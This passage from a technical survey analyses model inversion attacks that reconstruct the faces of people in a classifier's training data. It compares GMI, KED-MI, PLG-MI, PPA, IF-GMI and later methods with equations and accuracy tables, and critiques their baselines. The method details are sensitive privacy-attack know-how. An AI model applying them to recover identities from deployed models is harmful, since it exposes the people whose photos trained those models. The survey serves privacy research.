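where $D$ is the discriminator and $C(G(z))$ is the target model's confidence that the generated face shows the victim. The prior loss penalises faces that look unrealistic, and the identity loss penalises faces that the target model does not assign to the victim. The sum has the same shape as Bayes' rule in logarithms, although a discriminator's score is not a log-probability. The attacker starts from a random code, takes 1,500 steps, repeats this from five starting points and keeps the code with the lowest identity loss.

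Searching codes instead of pixels filters out most of the useless part of the gradient. Let $J$ be the table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. A pixel search with step size $\eta$ moves the image by $-\eta g$. A code search moves the code by $-\eta J^\top g$, which by the calculation of Peng and colleagues moves the image by approximately

$$-\eta\, J J^\top g$$

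Every such change is a combination of changes the generator can make. No change to the code produces static, so any part of $g$ that would add static disappears, and only the part that would alter the face remains.

### The model alone, the prior alone and both together

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, cropped to 64 by 64 pixels. The private data were 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people. The public data came from the remaining people, so the generator's training set contained no pictures of the victims. The three target models were VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, then a state-of-the-art face recognition network. To measure attack accuracy, the researchers trained an evaluation model on the same 1,000 people, and it identified 96% of real photographs correctly.

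Zhang and colleagues compared three attackers. The first has the target model but no generator, and searches over pixels. The second has a generator but no target model, and produces a realistic face, which serves as the prior-only baseline. The third has both. They repeated the comparison for attackers who also hold a damaged copy of one of the victim's photographs, because publishers often blur or cover faces to protect people's identity. One mask covers the centre of the face, including the eyes and nose, and a T-shaped one covers all the features that reveal identity. The generator takes the damaged photograph as an extra input and learns to complete it, while the pixel search uses it as a starting point.

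The table gives attack accuracy in per cent.

| Attacker's copy of the photograph | Prior alone | VGG16 alone | VGG16 and prior | ResNet-152 alone | ResNet-152 and prior | face.evoLVe alone | face.evoLVe and prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 46 |
| Blurred | 6 | 0 | 43 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| T-shaped mask | 20 | 11 | 58 | 11 | 63 | 11 | 64 |
| Centre masked | 34 | 14 | 78 | 9 | 80 | 12 | 82 |

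Without a photograph, the attacker almost never succeeds using the model or the prior alone, but reaches 46% accuracy on face.evoLVe using both. When any of the evaluation model's five most likely names counts as correct, accuracy is 1% with the model alone, 0% with the prior alone and 76% with both. The paper's abstract describes this gain as an improvement of "about 75%", meaning 75 percentage points.

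The generator alone fails because its training data contained nothing about the victim. It produces the same random faces whomever the attacker is targeting, and about one in 1,000 should match by luck. The model alone fails because a search over pixels doesn't extract the information its weights contain about the victim. The weights must contain that information, because adding a generator that had none raised the accuracy to 46%.

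So whatever makes the reconstructions for one name look more like that person than like someone else must come from the target model. The generator supplies what faces have in common and fills in details that barely affect the classifier's confidence, such as the exact shape of an ear. There is no sensible way to divide the 46 points between the model and the prior, just as neither the equation nor the rule in the two-number example could determine the record alone. However, all 46 points are leakage when measured against the prior-only baseline.

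The evaluation model has the same published design as face.evoLVe, which is a weakness because the two networks may make similar mistakes. The attack still reached 28% and 44% on the other two target models, which have different designs. A high score from the evaluation model also does not guarantee that people would recognise the face, a problem later studies examined.

The reconstructions were much less reliable for individual attributes than one might expect from the 46% identification rate. Another set of classifiers checked whether each reconstruction had the right attribute. Without a photograph, the combined attack got the person's sex right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for the generator alone and 47% for the pixel search. For glasses, the figures were 90%, 78% and 63%, so the 90% alone would greatly overstate how much information came from the model. The gain over the generator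 alone ranged from 9 percentage points for whether the person looked young to 23 for sex.

### What the visible part of a photograph contributes

With the centre of the face masked, the generator reached 34% accuracy without using the target model. It was given the rest of the victim's photograph, possibly including the mouth, and only had to fill in a plausible middle. The evaluation model could then recognise the person from the real parts. The T-shaped mask hides more of the identifying features, and the generator's accuracy fell to 20%. With a blurred copy of the photograph, its accuracy was 6%.

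Given the same masked photograph, the pixel search reached only 12% on face.evoLVe, less than the generator. The attacker starts from real pixels that already identify some people, so this 12% is not evidence that pixel search had begun to work on deep networks. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the evaluation model recognises the masked photograph alone, which would have shown whether the search added anything.

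When the attacker starts with a masked or blurred photograph, most of the apparent increase in risk on the two stronger networks comes from what the attacker already had. The attack reaches 82% with a masked photograph and 46% from scratch, but subtracting the prior-only baseline leaves gains of 48 and 46 points. The gain is 45 points with a blurred photograph and 44 with the T-shaped mask. On ResNet-152 it is also nearly constant, between 43 and 46 points. It grows substantially only on VGG16, from 28 points without a photograph to 44 with the centre masked.

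The gain can also be measured as a share of the faces that the generator misses on its own. For masked faces, the generator alone misses 66%, so a gain of 48 points is equivalent to nearly three-quarters of the misses. When no part of the face is visible, the gain is 46 points out of 100, which is less than half. By this measure, the model helps more when part of the face is visible. By either measure, 82% is not a measure of what the model reveals, because it includes the 34% of faces that the generator gets right alone.

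The distance to the nearest training photograph shows a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues measured it between the feature lists that the evaluation model computes for two images, so the unit has no everyday meaning. The attack on face.evoLVe from scratch reduced the distance from 2,369 for the generator alone to 1,924. The generator with a masked photograph and no target model reached 1,773, although it identified fewer people. A reconstruction that contains a large piece of the real photograph is close to that photograph even when the invented part matches no real person.

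### How much public data the attacker needs

Zhang and colleagues also varied the public data. They first kept CelebA as the source but reduced the number of people in the generator's training set from 1,000 to 100. Then they replaced CelebA with PubFig83, which has 13,600 photographs of 83 people, more of whom wear sunglasses than in CelebA. They tested these photographs both unaltered and after rotating them to level the eyes and cropping out the background. The table shows attack accuracy in per cent.

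| Public data | VGG | LeNet | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 1,000 people (1:1) | 78 | 81 | 77 |
| CelebA, 250 people (1:4) | 77 | 75 | 77 |
| CelebA, 160 people (1:6) | 75 | 77 | 77 |
| CelebA, 100 people (1:10) | 72 | 75 | 70 |
| PubFig83, unprocessed | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| PubFig83, aligned and cropped | 67 | 66 | 70 |
| No public data, pixel search | 14 | 9 | 12 |

Cutting the number of people by 90% reduced performance by only 6 or 7 percentage points. Switching to the unprocessed PubFig83 photographs reduced it by 21 to 30 points, and simple alignment and cropping recovered about half or more of that loss. Much of the mismatch therefore came from how the faces were framed rather than whose they were.

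These figures do not describe an attack from scratch, however. With no photograph, the pixel search scored 0% on all three networks in the main experiment. The 14%, 9% and 12% in the last row exactly match its scores with the centre of the face masked, and the combined attack's 77% to 81% is also in the range for masked faces. Zhang and colleagues do not mention a mask in describing this test, but the matching scores are strong evidence that they used one. The 9% is listed for ResNet-152 in the earlier comparison, but for LeNet, a much smaller network, in this one. Either one of the labels is wrong or two networks happened to get the same score.

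The masked photograph already gives the attacker the hair, the outline of the face and the lighting, so the attacker needs less from the generator. The test therefore probably understates how much the quality of the public data matters when there is no photograph to start from. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the appropriate baseline, which is how well a generator trained on unprocessed PubFig83 photographs completes masked faces without the target model. A generator trained on CelebA reaches 34% without the target model. If the PubFig83 generator did as well, the target model would be adding only 14 to 22 points, but that generator would probably do worse, which would make the gain larger. Later attacks that start without a photograph also use stronger generators, such as the one that Chen, Kahla and colleagues trained specifically for inversion in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional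 Model Inversion Attacks*.

### Handwritten digits and chest X-rays

The public data can help even when they show different classes from the private data. In a test on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the private data were the 34,265 images of the digits 5 to 9, and the public data were images of 0 to 4. Pixel search alone reached an attack accuracy of 40%, and adding the generator raised this to 80%. Zhang and colleagues omitted the prior-only baseline because its results were close to random guessing, which for five digits means about 20%. The digit classifier was also a convolutional network, though a small one, so pixel search can partly succeed on such networks.

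For chest X-rays, they attacked a network that distinguishes seven diagnostic classes, using 10,000 private images and 10,000 public images with other labels. Pixel search scored 14%, no better than guessing among seven equally likely classes, and the full attack scored 71%. They report no result for the generator alone.

In both cases the attack recovers class representatives, which need not expose any one writer or patient.

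### Predictive power and invertibility

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model which predicts well is unavoidably vulnerable to inversion. Their theorem compares two models, and it applies equally when the attacker already has part of the picture. Leaving that part out keeps the notation short. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of faces in general, $p(x \mid y)$ the true distribution of pictures of person $y$, and $p_f(y \mid x)$ the confidence of model $f$ that image $x$ shows that person. They define the model's predictive power for $y$ as

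$$U_f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x) - \log p_f(y)\big]$$

where $p_f(y)$ is the model's confidence in $y$ without the image, averaged over faces in general. A model has high predictive power if it is much more confident in the name when it receives a picture of that person.

The best an attacker can do with model $f$ is to combine it with the prior by Bayes' rule:

$$p_f(x \mid y) = \frac{p_f(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p_f(y)}$$

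The theorem states that if one model has at least as much predictive power as another for every $y$, then the attacker's distribution from that model is at least as close to the true one. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the attacker's, taken over true examples. The proof takes one line once Bayes' rule is substituted into this definition:

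$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,p_f(x \mid y)\big) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,p(x)\big) - U_f(y)$$

The first term on the right is the error of an attacker who has the prior but no access to the model. It doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when we compare two models, and only predictive power remains. Predictive power is therefore the amount by which access to the model reduces that attacker's error.

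Suppose the attacker considers four faces equally likely and only one belongs to the victim. The prior-only error is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. A strong classifier's confidence in the victim's name is 0.9 for the right face and 0.1 for each of the others, an average of 0.3 over the four faces. Its predictive power is $\log_2(0.9/0.3)$, or about 1.58 bits, and the attacker ends up 75% sure of the right face. A weaker classifier's confidence is 0.6 for the right face and 0.2 for each of the others, which also averages 0.3. Its predictive power is 1 bit, and the attacker ends up 50% sure.

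The result assumes that the attacker can estimate $p(x)$ fairly well, and the proof uses the true $p(x)$. If the prior is wrong, the average $p_f(y)$ also changes, so the model with more predictive power does not necessarily reveal more. If the prior gives the victim's real face zero probability, the attacker's error is infinite with either model. The theorem describes the best conclusion an attacker could draw from the model, and a particular search may fall far short of that, as the pixel search did on deep networks.

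To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues varied the predictive power of their target models in three ways: using more training images per class, randomly switching off parts of the network during training (which reduces overfitting), and adding normalisation layers. The attacks generally worked better on models with higher predictive power, and this held across several network designs.

Yeom and colleagues had linked vulnerability to overfitting, which for a given training performance means lower accuracy on new data. Their measure, attribute advantage, counts only what is specific to members of the training set, while Zhang and colleagues measure how well the attacker learns the population pattern. An attack on a good model may therefore score high on Zhang and colleagues' measure and close to zero on attribute advantage.

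Accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict how vulnerable a classifier is. In the 2015 experiments, the least accurate network gave the most recognisable faces because pixel search worked better on its simple structure. Peng and colleagues found a similar exception when the attack used a generator. They fine-tuned a face classifier with an extra reward for gradients that point along the face surface. Its accuracy on test photographs fell from 96.5% to 93.8%, but attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8%. More fine-tuning reduced the classifier's accuracy to 91.8% and attack accuracy to 69.7%. The rise of about three points is small, and they ran only one attack per model, but a second network design showed the same rise and fall. Neither finding contradicts the theorem, which doesn't cover test accuracy or how easily a search finds the answer.

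### Differential privacy on the digit classifier

Zhang and colleagues also claim that differential privacy barely helps against their attack. They could not train useful face recognition networks with a privacy guarantee, so they tested the claim on MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as private data and 5 to 9 as public data. They trained models with $\varepsilon$ of about 10, 5, 1 and 0.1 by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise, and they also trained one with no guarantee. The attacker had digits with the centre masked.

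At every setting, even $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack was more accurate than the generator alone. A stricter privacy guarantee made little difference, and the attack was more accurate at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ than at $\varepsilon = 1$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that restricting what a network learns from individual examples may lead it to learn more of the general features of a class, which the attack recovers. But they also trained the model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at a tenth of the usual learning rate to keep it stable, so the improvement could have another cause.

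They explain the overall result by saying that differential privacy protects single records and is not designed to hide what a class looks like. MNIST has about 7,000 images of each digit, so removing one image of a 3 hardly changes what a network learns about the digit's shape. The critics in the previous section refused to call this kind of inference a privacy violation, and they have a good case for digits, since the shape of a 3 is not secret.

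The argument is stronger for faces. CelebA's private set has about 30 photographs per person, and a guarantee for single records protects each photograph separately, while the attack targets what they have in common. *Deep Models Under the GAN* made this point earlier about models that several people train together. Its attack uses a GAN to produce a picture that is almost indistinguishable from a photograph on the victim's phone. Because that picture was never in the training data, producing it does not violate a guarantee for single records. The paper suggests setting the guarantee at the right level, for instance by protecting everything from one user or device as a unit. The MNIST experiment did not test that kind of protection, so it is not evidence that differential privacy for whole people would fail.

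## Stronger priors and mismatched public data

The attack in *The Secret Revealer* identified at most 46% of its targets when it had no photograph to start from, even though its generator had trained on other people from the same collection as the victims. Some later attacks exceed 90% on some face classifiers with a generator trained on a different collection. Part of that progress comes from better generators, which make the prior stronger, and the rest from better searches, which extract more from the target model with the same prior.

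An attacker can train a generator on public data and search its latent codes, as Zhang and colleagues did. The attacker can also use public data to train an inverse network, which takes the target model's outputs and returns an input that could have produced them.

### Training an inverse network

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, trained inverse networks with only black-box access. Their attacker submits each public image $a$ to the target model, records the list of confidences $f(a)$, and trains a network $G$ to turn the confidences back into the image by minimising

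$$\mathbb{E}_a\,\big\lVert G(\text{trunc}_m(f(a))) - a \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\text{trunc}_m$ keeps the $m$ highest confidences and sets the others to zero, because many services publish only the top few. With $m = 2$, the list (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). The attacker then enters the confidences that the target model returned for somebody else's photograph and gets an image back in one pass. The photograph need not come from the training data; a user may have just submitted it. To get a class representative instead, the attacker sets $m = 1$ and enters only a name.

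The squared error determines what the network produces when it has little to go on. The output with the lowest expected error for a truncated list $v$ is the average of all public images that produce that list:

$$G^*(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[a \mid \text{trunc}_m(f(a)) = v\big]$$

If the confidences contained no information, the inverse network would output the average public face, which is its prior-only baseline. With $m = 1$, the output is roughly an average of the public faces that the target model labels as the victim. The target model determines which strangers' faces are averaged, but all the pixels come from those faces.

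In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the victim's photograph was a side view and the classifier distinguished 530 people. The inverse network produced a frontal face when given the top 10 or 50 confidences, and a side view when given the top 100. The attacker's public photographs were mostly frontal, so the prior learned from them determined the pose until the confidences contained enough information to correct it.

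Yang and colleagues also compared three kinds of public data. They trained their face classifier on FaceScrub, a collection of actors' photographs. They then trained a first inverse network on FaceScrub photographs that the classifier had not used, and a second on CelebA, after removing 296 people who appear in both collections. They trained a third on CIFAR-10, which has pictures of aeroplanes, cats, ships and other subjects but no category for faces. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the second kind of public data consisted of the five digits missing from the private data.

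Yang and colleagues present the results as pictures, without scores. The reconstructions looked better when the public data were closer to the private data. CelebA was close enough to give accurate-looking faces, and the digits 5, 6, 7 and 9 came out fairly well although the inverse network had never trained on them. CIFAR-10 gave poor results. Yang and colleagues suggest that a face classifier extracts too little from pictures of objects for its confidences to be informative. But an inverse network that has never trained on faces would also have difficulty reconstructing them, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

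The first condition gave the attacker other pictures of the victims, because a classifier's test photographs show the same people as its training photographs. The CelebA condition is a better guide to what an attacker can do with pictures of strangers.

### Using the target model to train the generator

Most later work went into searching latent codes. Later papers call Zhang and colleagues' attack GMI, and the attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 goes by the name KED-MI. It brings the target model's labels into the training of the generator. The attacker submits every public photograph to the target model and records its confidence $T_k(x)$ in each private name $k$. Nobody in the public photographs has any of these names, so the confidences measure resemblance. The discriminator must reproduce them, in addition to separating real photographs from generated ones, and its loss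 therefore contains the term

$$-\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k(x)\,\log p_D(k \mid x)$$

where $K$ is the number of names and $p_D(k \mid x)$ is the discriminator's probability for name $k$. The generator trains to match the features that the discriminator computes from real photographs. This pushes it to vary the details that distinguish the private names from one another. A further term favours images that get a confident classification, because the private photographs would get one too.

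KED-MI also searches for the mean and spread of a distribution of latent codes whose images should all score well, instead of the single code that GMI looks for. Chen and colleagues chose this because one name corresponds to many photographs. Searching for a distribution probably also helps because an image that merely fools the classifier is likely to lose its high score when its code changes slightly.

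They measured the effect of each change on a VGG16 network trained on CelebA. GMI had an attack accuracy of 21%. The labels alone raised it to 35%, the cloud alone to 47%, and both together to 62%. Adding the confidence term raised it to 72%. The cloud, a better search with the old generator, gave the largest gain of any single change. On ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, accuracy rose from just over 30% to 81%. The GMI figures are lower than those in *The Secret Revealer*, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues averaged five attempts, while Zhang and colleagues kept the most promising of five.

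An experiment on handwritten digits shows how much the labels help when the prior is wrong. The target model was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the public data contained only 5 to 9. When GMI attacked the digit 0, it tended to produce a 6, the closest shape its generator could make. The target model classified the 6 as a 0 because it had no class for 6, but an evaluation model trained on all ten digits did not. KED-MI did produce zeros, and its accuracy was 68%, compared with 8% for GMI. Zhang and colleagues had reported 80% for GMI when the target model was trained on 5 to 9 and the public data contained 0 to 4, so the result depends heavily on which digits the generator was trained on, or on how the evaluation model was built.

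KED-MI trains its generator on public photographs using the target model's labels, so the generator reflects information from the target model as well as what the attacker knew beforehand. The proper prior-only baseline is a generator trained on the same photographs without those labels.

PLG-MI, from 2023, uses the labels more directly. For each private name, the attacker selects the public photographs to which the target model gives that name with the highest confidence, and labels them with it. The attacker then uses these pseudo-labels to train a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a name as well as a latent code. The attacker can enter the victim's name and search only among images of the type the target model associates with it. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested both attacks on the same FaceScrub classifier with public data from another collection.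 PLG-MI reached 76% and KED-MI 13%.

### One generator for many target models

KED-MI and PLG-MI need a new generator for every target model. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) used a StyleGAN2 that others had already trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 high-quality face photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN2 first converts the random latent code into a second code, in which features such as hair colour are easier to change separately. The attack (PPA) searches these second codes. PPA used the same generator, without retraining, against classifiers of several designs trained on two collections of faces. Producing 200 images took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

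Struppek and colleagues also changed the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the target model's raw score for the victim is $p - 1$, where $p$ is its confidence in the victim's name. At a confidence of 0.99 this is only −0.01, so the search almost stops, although the face may still have the wrong features from its random starting point. They replaced it with the Poincaré distance

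$$d(u, v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u\rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

where $u$ is the list of raw scores, scaled so that their absolute values add up to one, and $v$ has 0.9999 in the victim's position and zeros elsewhere. As $u$ approaches $v$, both factors in the denominator approach zero, so small remaining differences still produce a large gradient.

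The attack starts from 2,000 random codes and keeps the 200 whose images the target model assigns to the victim with the highest confidence. During the search, it crops each image at random before passing it to the target model. At the end, it applies 100 random transformations to each result and keeps the 50 images with the highest average confidence. This last step needs no knowledge of the victim. In one example, the target model gave three quite different faces a confidence near 1.0 for the same person, but their average confidence under random transformations was close to zero.

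The full attack reached 94% accuracy against a ResNeSt-101 classifier trained on FaceScrub. Accuracy was 80% without the final selection and 76% with cross-entropy in place of the new loss. Adding back a discriminator term, as in GMI, reduced accuracy to 79%. Struppek and colleagues had left this term out because it pulls the images towards the public data and away from the private data. Replacing StyleGAN2 with BigGAN, an older design that they trained on FFHQ themselves, reduced accuracy to 58%. Both generators were trained on the same public photographs, so the strength of a generative prior depends on how well the generator has learned the photographs, as well as on what they show.

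In a separate comparison on a ResNet-18 classifier, PPA by Struppek and colleagues reached 88%, while the variational attack by Wang and colleagues reached 62%. Both attacks used the same custom-trained StyleGAN2, so the difference did not come from the prior.

### Searching inside the generator and retuning it

Every attack described so far returns an image that the generator can produce from some latent code. Qiu and colleagues relaxed this limit with an attack called IF-GMI. StyleGAN2 builds an image in successive blocks. The first blocks set the pose and the shape of the face, and the last add fine detail. IF-GMI first finds a good code, then directly adjusts the numbers that the first block passes to the second. It sends the result through the second block, adjusts that block's output, and so on. This lets it produce images that no code can. To keep the images realistic, it limits how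 far each set of numbers may move from its starting values.

On the first 100 people in CelebA, searching these intermediate features raised attack accuracy from 80% to 95%. The limit on movement made almost no difference: accuracy was 94.5% without it and 94.7% with it. The number of blocks searched matters more. Accuracy was highest with three in the test Qiu and colleagues show, and they warn that searching more blocks can overfit the target model and produce unrealistic images.

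The table gives their attack accuracies, in per cent, against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. A random guess among the 530 people is right 0.2% of the time. MetFaces contains 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum. LOMMA is an add-on that trains copies of the target model and searches against all of them at once, using a modified loss.

| Attack | Generator trained on FFHQ | Generator trained on MetFaces |
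|---|---|---|
| GMI | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| GMI with LOMMA | 82.8 | 16.0 |
| KED-MI | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| PLG-MI | 75.8 | 43.8 |
| PPA | 96.2 | 62.8 |
| IF-GMI | 97.9 | 94.9 |

With FFHQ, LOMMA raised GMI's accuracy sixfold without a better generator, so GMI's poor result came mainly from its search. With MetFaces, the same add-on reached only 16% accuracy, because a better search helps much less when the generator makes the wrong kind of face.

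The comparison is somewhat unfair to GMI, KED-MI and PLG-MI, whose generators were designed for images of 64 by 64 pixels. Qiu and colleagues added layers to these generators so that they could produce images of 256 by 256. The ranking also depends on the measure. With MetFaces, the reconstructions from PLG-MI were closer on average to the nearest private photograph than those from IF-GMI, as measured by a separate face recognition network.

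The attacker can also retrain the generator instead of searching beyond its range. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, note that earlier attacks keep the generator fixed during the search, so faces like the victim's may remain improbable. Their method, PPDG-MI, runs an existing attack and selects the reconstructions whose confidence scores stay highest under random transformations. It then fine-tunes the generator to make images near these more probable, and attacks again with it. For small images, the attacker fine-tunes on the public data and the selected reconstructions together. For StyleGAN2, the method moves only a few nearby images towards each selected reconstruction, because fitting the whole generator to the reconstructions ruined its images.

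In an example with points on a plane, the original attack placed only a few of its guesses near the centre of the target class, while the retuned attack placed all of them there. The centre is the most typical point of the class, so retuning produced a better class representative rather than a copy of any training example. Peng and colleagues report improvements over existing attacks with white-box access, with black-box access, and when the attacker sees only the predicted label. An obvious weakness is that if the target model consistently misclassifies a first-round face as the target person, retuning makes that face more probable. The selection step reduces this risk, but it relies on the same target model.

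### Noisy gradients and realistic images

In Peng and colleagues' 2025 geometric account, the generator acts as a filter that removes the noisy part of the gradient, which points off the surface of realistic images. The account also explains why mismatched public data hurt. The filter keeps only directions along the surface of images the generator can make, so a generator trained only on painted faces discards any part of the gradient that would add a feature the paintings lack, even if the target model provides it. Searching intermediate features, as IF-GMI does, widens the filter, which lets through more of the useful gradient and probably more of the noise.

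To test the account, Peng and colleagues needed to change a classifier's alignment. They estimated the surface of natural images with the decoder of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and fine-tuned face classifiers to minimise

$$L_{\text{CE}} - \beta\,\frac{\lVert P\,g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $g$ is the gradient of the summed class scores with respect to the image, $P$ keeps the part of it along the surface, and $\beta$ sets the weight of alignment. This is the fine-tuning that, as described earlier, first raised attack accuracy by about three points and then pushed it below its starting value. The peak came when alignment in training had risen from 0.18 to 0.34, and the fall came at 0.41. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the classifier's declining accuracy on ordinary photographs. That is plausible, but accuracy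 was declining throughout, so the experiment never changed alignment alone.

A second test left the classifier unchanged and tried to clean the gradient during the attack. The method, AlignMI, makes 50 slightly altered versions of the current image and averages their gradients. Averaging keeps the components that the versions share and mostly cancels the random ones. Adding noise to make the versions raised PPA's accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. Cropping, flipping and rotating worked better, raising accuracy on classifiers trained on FaceScrub from 82% to 94% for ResNet-18 and from 71% to 84% for ResNeSt-50. With AlignMI, the attack took between 1.5 and about 3 times as long.

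These gains are consistent with the account but don't prove it, because an image that scores well in 50 versions is also less likely to be one that only fools the classifier. KED-MI gets the same advantage from using a distribution of latent codes, and PPA gets it from random crops.

### The newest attacks

The largest recent gains on undefended models come from very small changes to the search. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) kept PPA's generator and the target models fixed, made the initial step size ten times larger, and replaced the Poincaré loss. It tested two replacements: ordinary cross-entropy, and cross-entropy with a target slightly above 1 for the victim's name and slightly below 0 for every other name. The second loss still has a gradient of about −0.05 when the model is fully confident, so the search does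 not stall.

The stronger variant raised attack accuracy on an undefended ResNet-152 from 82% to 97% for FaceScrub and from 46% to 70% for CelebA. The attacker had the same prior and the same target model, so the older figures had understated how much that attacker could recover from the model. The difference was even larger on models trained to resist inversion. With one such defence, NegLS, standard PPA reached 10.5% on FaceScrub and the adapted attack reached 69%. The original figure was low mostly because the search had got stuck. Smith and colleagues picked the best variant for each model afterwards, using the evaluation model, which an attacker would not have. This favours the new attack slightly, but cannot account for a gap of nearly 60 points.

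Attackers have also begun to use diffusion models as priors. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) attacks distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that developers train on in place of a much larger real one. A practical obstacle is that the usual diffusion network predicts the noise in an image, whereas an attacker wants to impose conditions on the image itself. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image,

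$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\hat\epsilon$ the predicted noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ the share of the original signal that remains. When that share is small, the division magnifies every error in the prediction. The attack therefore trains two networks, one that predicts the noise and one that predicts the clean image, and applies its conditions to the second.

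It is unclear whether diffusion models are stronger priors than StyleGAN2 in attacks on classifiers, because the main comparisons cover only GANs. How these priors behave when a defender adds noise belongs under privacy guarantees.

There is also no reliable ranking of the GAN attacks. Three groups tested PPA on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, using a generator trained on FFHQ. Struppek and colleagues report 88% accuracy, Qiu and colleagues 96%, and Peng and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, 82%. Each group trained its own target model, and they did not all use the same version of the generator. The gaps between their results are as large as many of the improvements reported for new attacks. AlignMI raises accuracy on this type of network from a baseline of 82% to 94%, but that is below the 96% that Qiu and colleagues report for PPA alone.

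Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built *MIBench*, a common benchmark, to address this problem. They point out that new attacks are often compared with only a few others, at the image size that suits the new attack. MIBench reimplements 12 attacks and 7 defences in one toolbox. Its main experiments all use FFHQ as public data and FaceScrub as private data, with the same target model for every attack at a given image size. This removes some of the accidental differences. But the attacks still use different generator designs, including StyleGAN2, simpler GANs and GANs built for inversion, so an attack can rank higher because of a better generator or a better search. The main experiments also test only one pair of public and private datasets.

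### What "no overlapping identities" allows

Most of these papers state that nobody in the public data appears in the private data. This rules out the attacker's crudest advantage, a generator trained on the victim's own photographs, but the attacker still has a large advantage when both sets come from the same collection.

In the standard CelebA test, the public and private photographs show different people but were prepared in the same way and have much the same style. A real attacker would need photographs gathered and prepared in the same way as the private ones.

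Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of public data matters by attacking the same VGG16 network, trained on CelebA, with three public sets. KED-MI reached 72% with the rest of CelebA, half that (36%) with FFHQ, and 13% with FaceScrub. GMI reached 21%, 15% and 3% with the same sets. Chen and colleagues report that no public set shared a person with the private data, so shared identities cannot explain the differences. For FaceScrub, they suggest low resolution, poor lighting and partly visible faces as causes.

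The prior-only baseline should be about one in 1,000 for each of these generators, so the gain over it is real in every case, including the 72%. But each gain is specific to one attacker. By this measure, an attacker with the rest of CelebA extracted over five times as much from the same network as an attacker with FaceScrub.

The 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues found that even two parts of CelebA differ. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares how similar images are within each set and between the sets:

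$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two private images, $y$ and $y'$ are two public images, and $k$ measures the similarity between two images. The value is zero if the distributions are the same. A test based on this value detected a difference between the private and public parts of CelebA more reliably as the number of images grew. However, with enough images, such a test will detect even a small difference.

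They then varied the gap by drawing a share $\alpha$ of the generator's training images from the public data and the rest from the private data. Attacks became steadily less successful as $\alpha$ and the gap grew, for both FFHQ and FaceScrub. The experiment overstates the effect of resemblance alone, because at every setting below $\alpha = 1$ the generator trained on some of the victims' own photographs, which gave the attacker information about the victims as well as a better match in style.

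A separate public dataset can still contain some of the same people as the private one. Yang and colleagues removed 296 people from CelebA because they also appear in FaceScrub, where they make up more than half of the 530 people. An attacker who trained on CelebA without removing them would have pictures of most of the victims.

### How much distribution shift the attacks survive

Struppek and colleagues claim that strong attacks are possible even under "strong distributional shifts". Their evidence covers two very different kinds of shift. In one, the public FFHQ photographs show the whole head and the background, while the private photographs are tightly cropped faces at lower resolution. Using a generator trained on FFHQ, their attack, PPA, reached 94% accuracy on FaceScrub and 83% on CelebA against ResNeSt-101 classifiers. Much of this mismatch is in the framing, which the attacker can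 correct by cropping and resizing the generated images. Without the central crop, accuracy on FaceScrub fell from 94% to 84%. The earlier PubFig83 test in *The Secret Revealer* is consistent with this.

MetFaces is a harder test because the faces themselves differ. With the MetFaces generator, PPA fell to 75% on FaceScrub and 37% on CelebA. Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that the attack revealed characteristic features for some people and failed for others. They had argued that the public data must cover the features people use to recognise each other, but that backgrounds and clothing may differ. FFHQ meets that condition much better than MetFaces, which consists of 1,336 works of art. MetFaces is also about fifty times smaller than FFHQ, so the test cannot separate the effect of artistic style from that of less variety.

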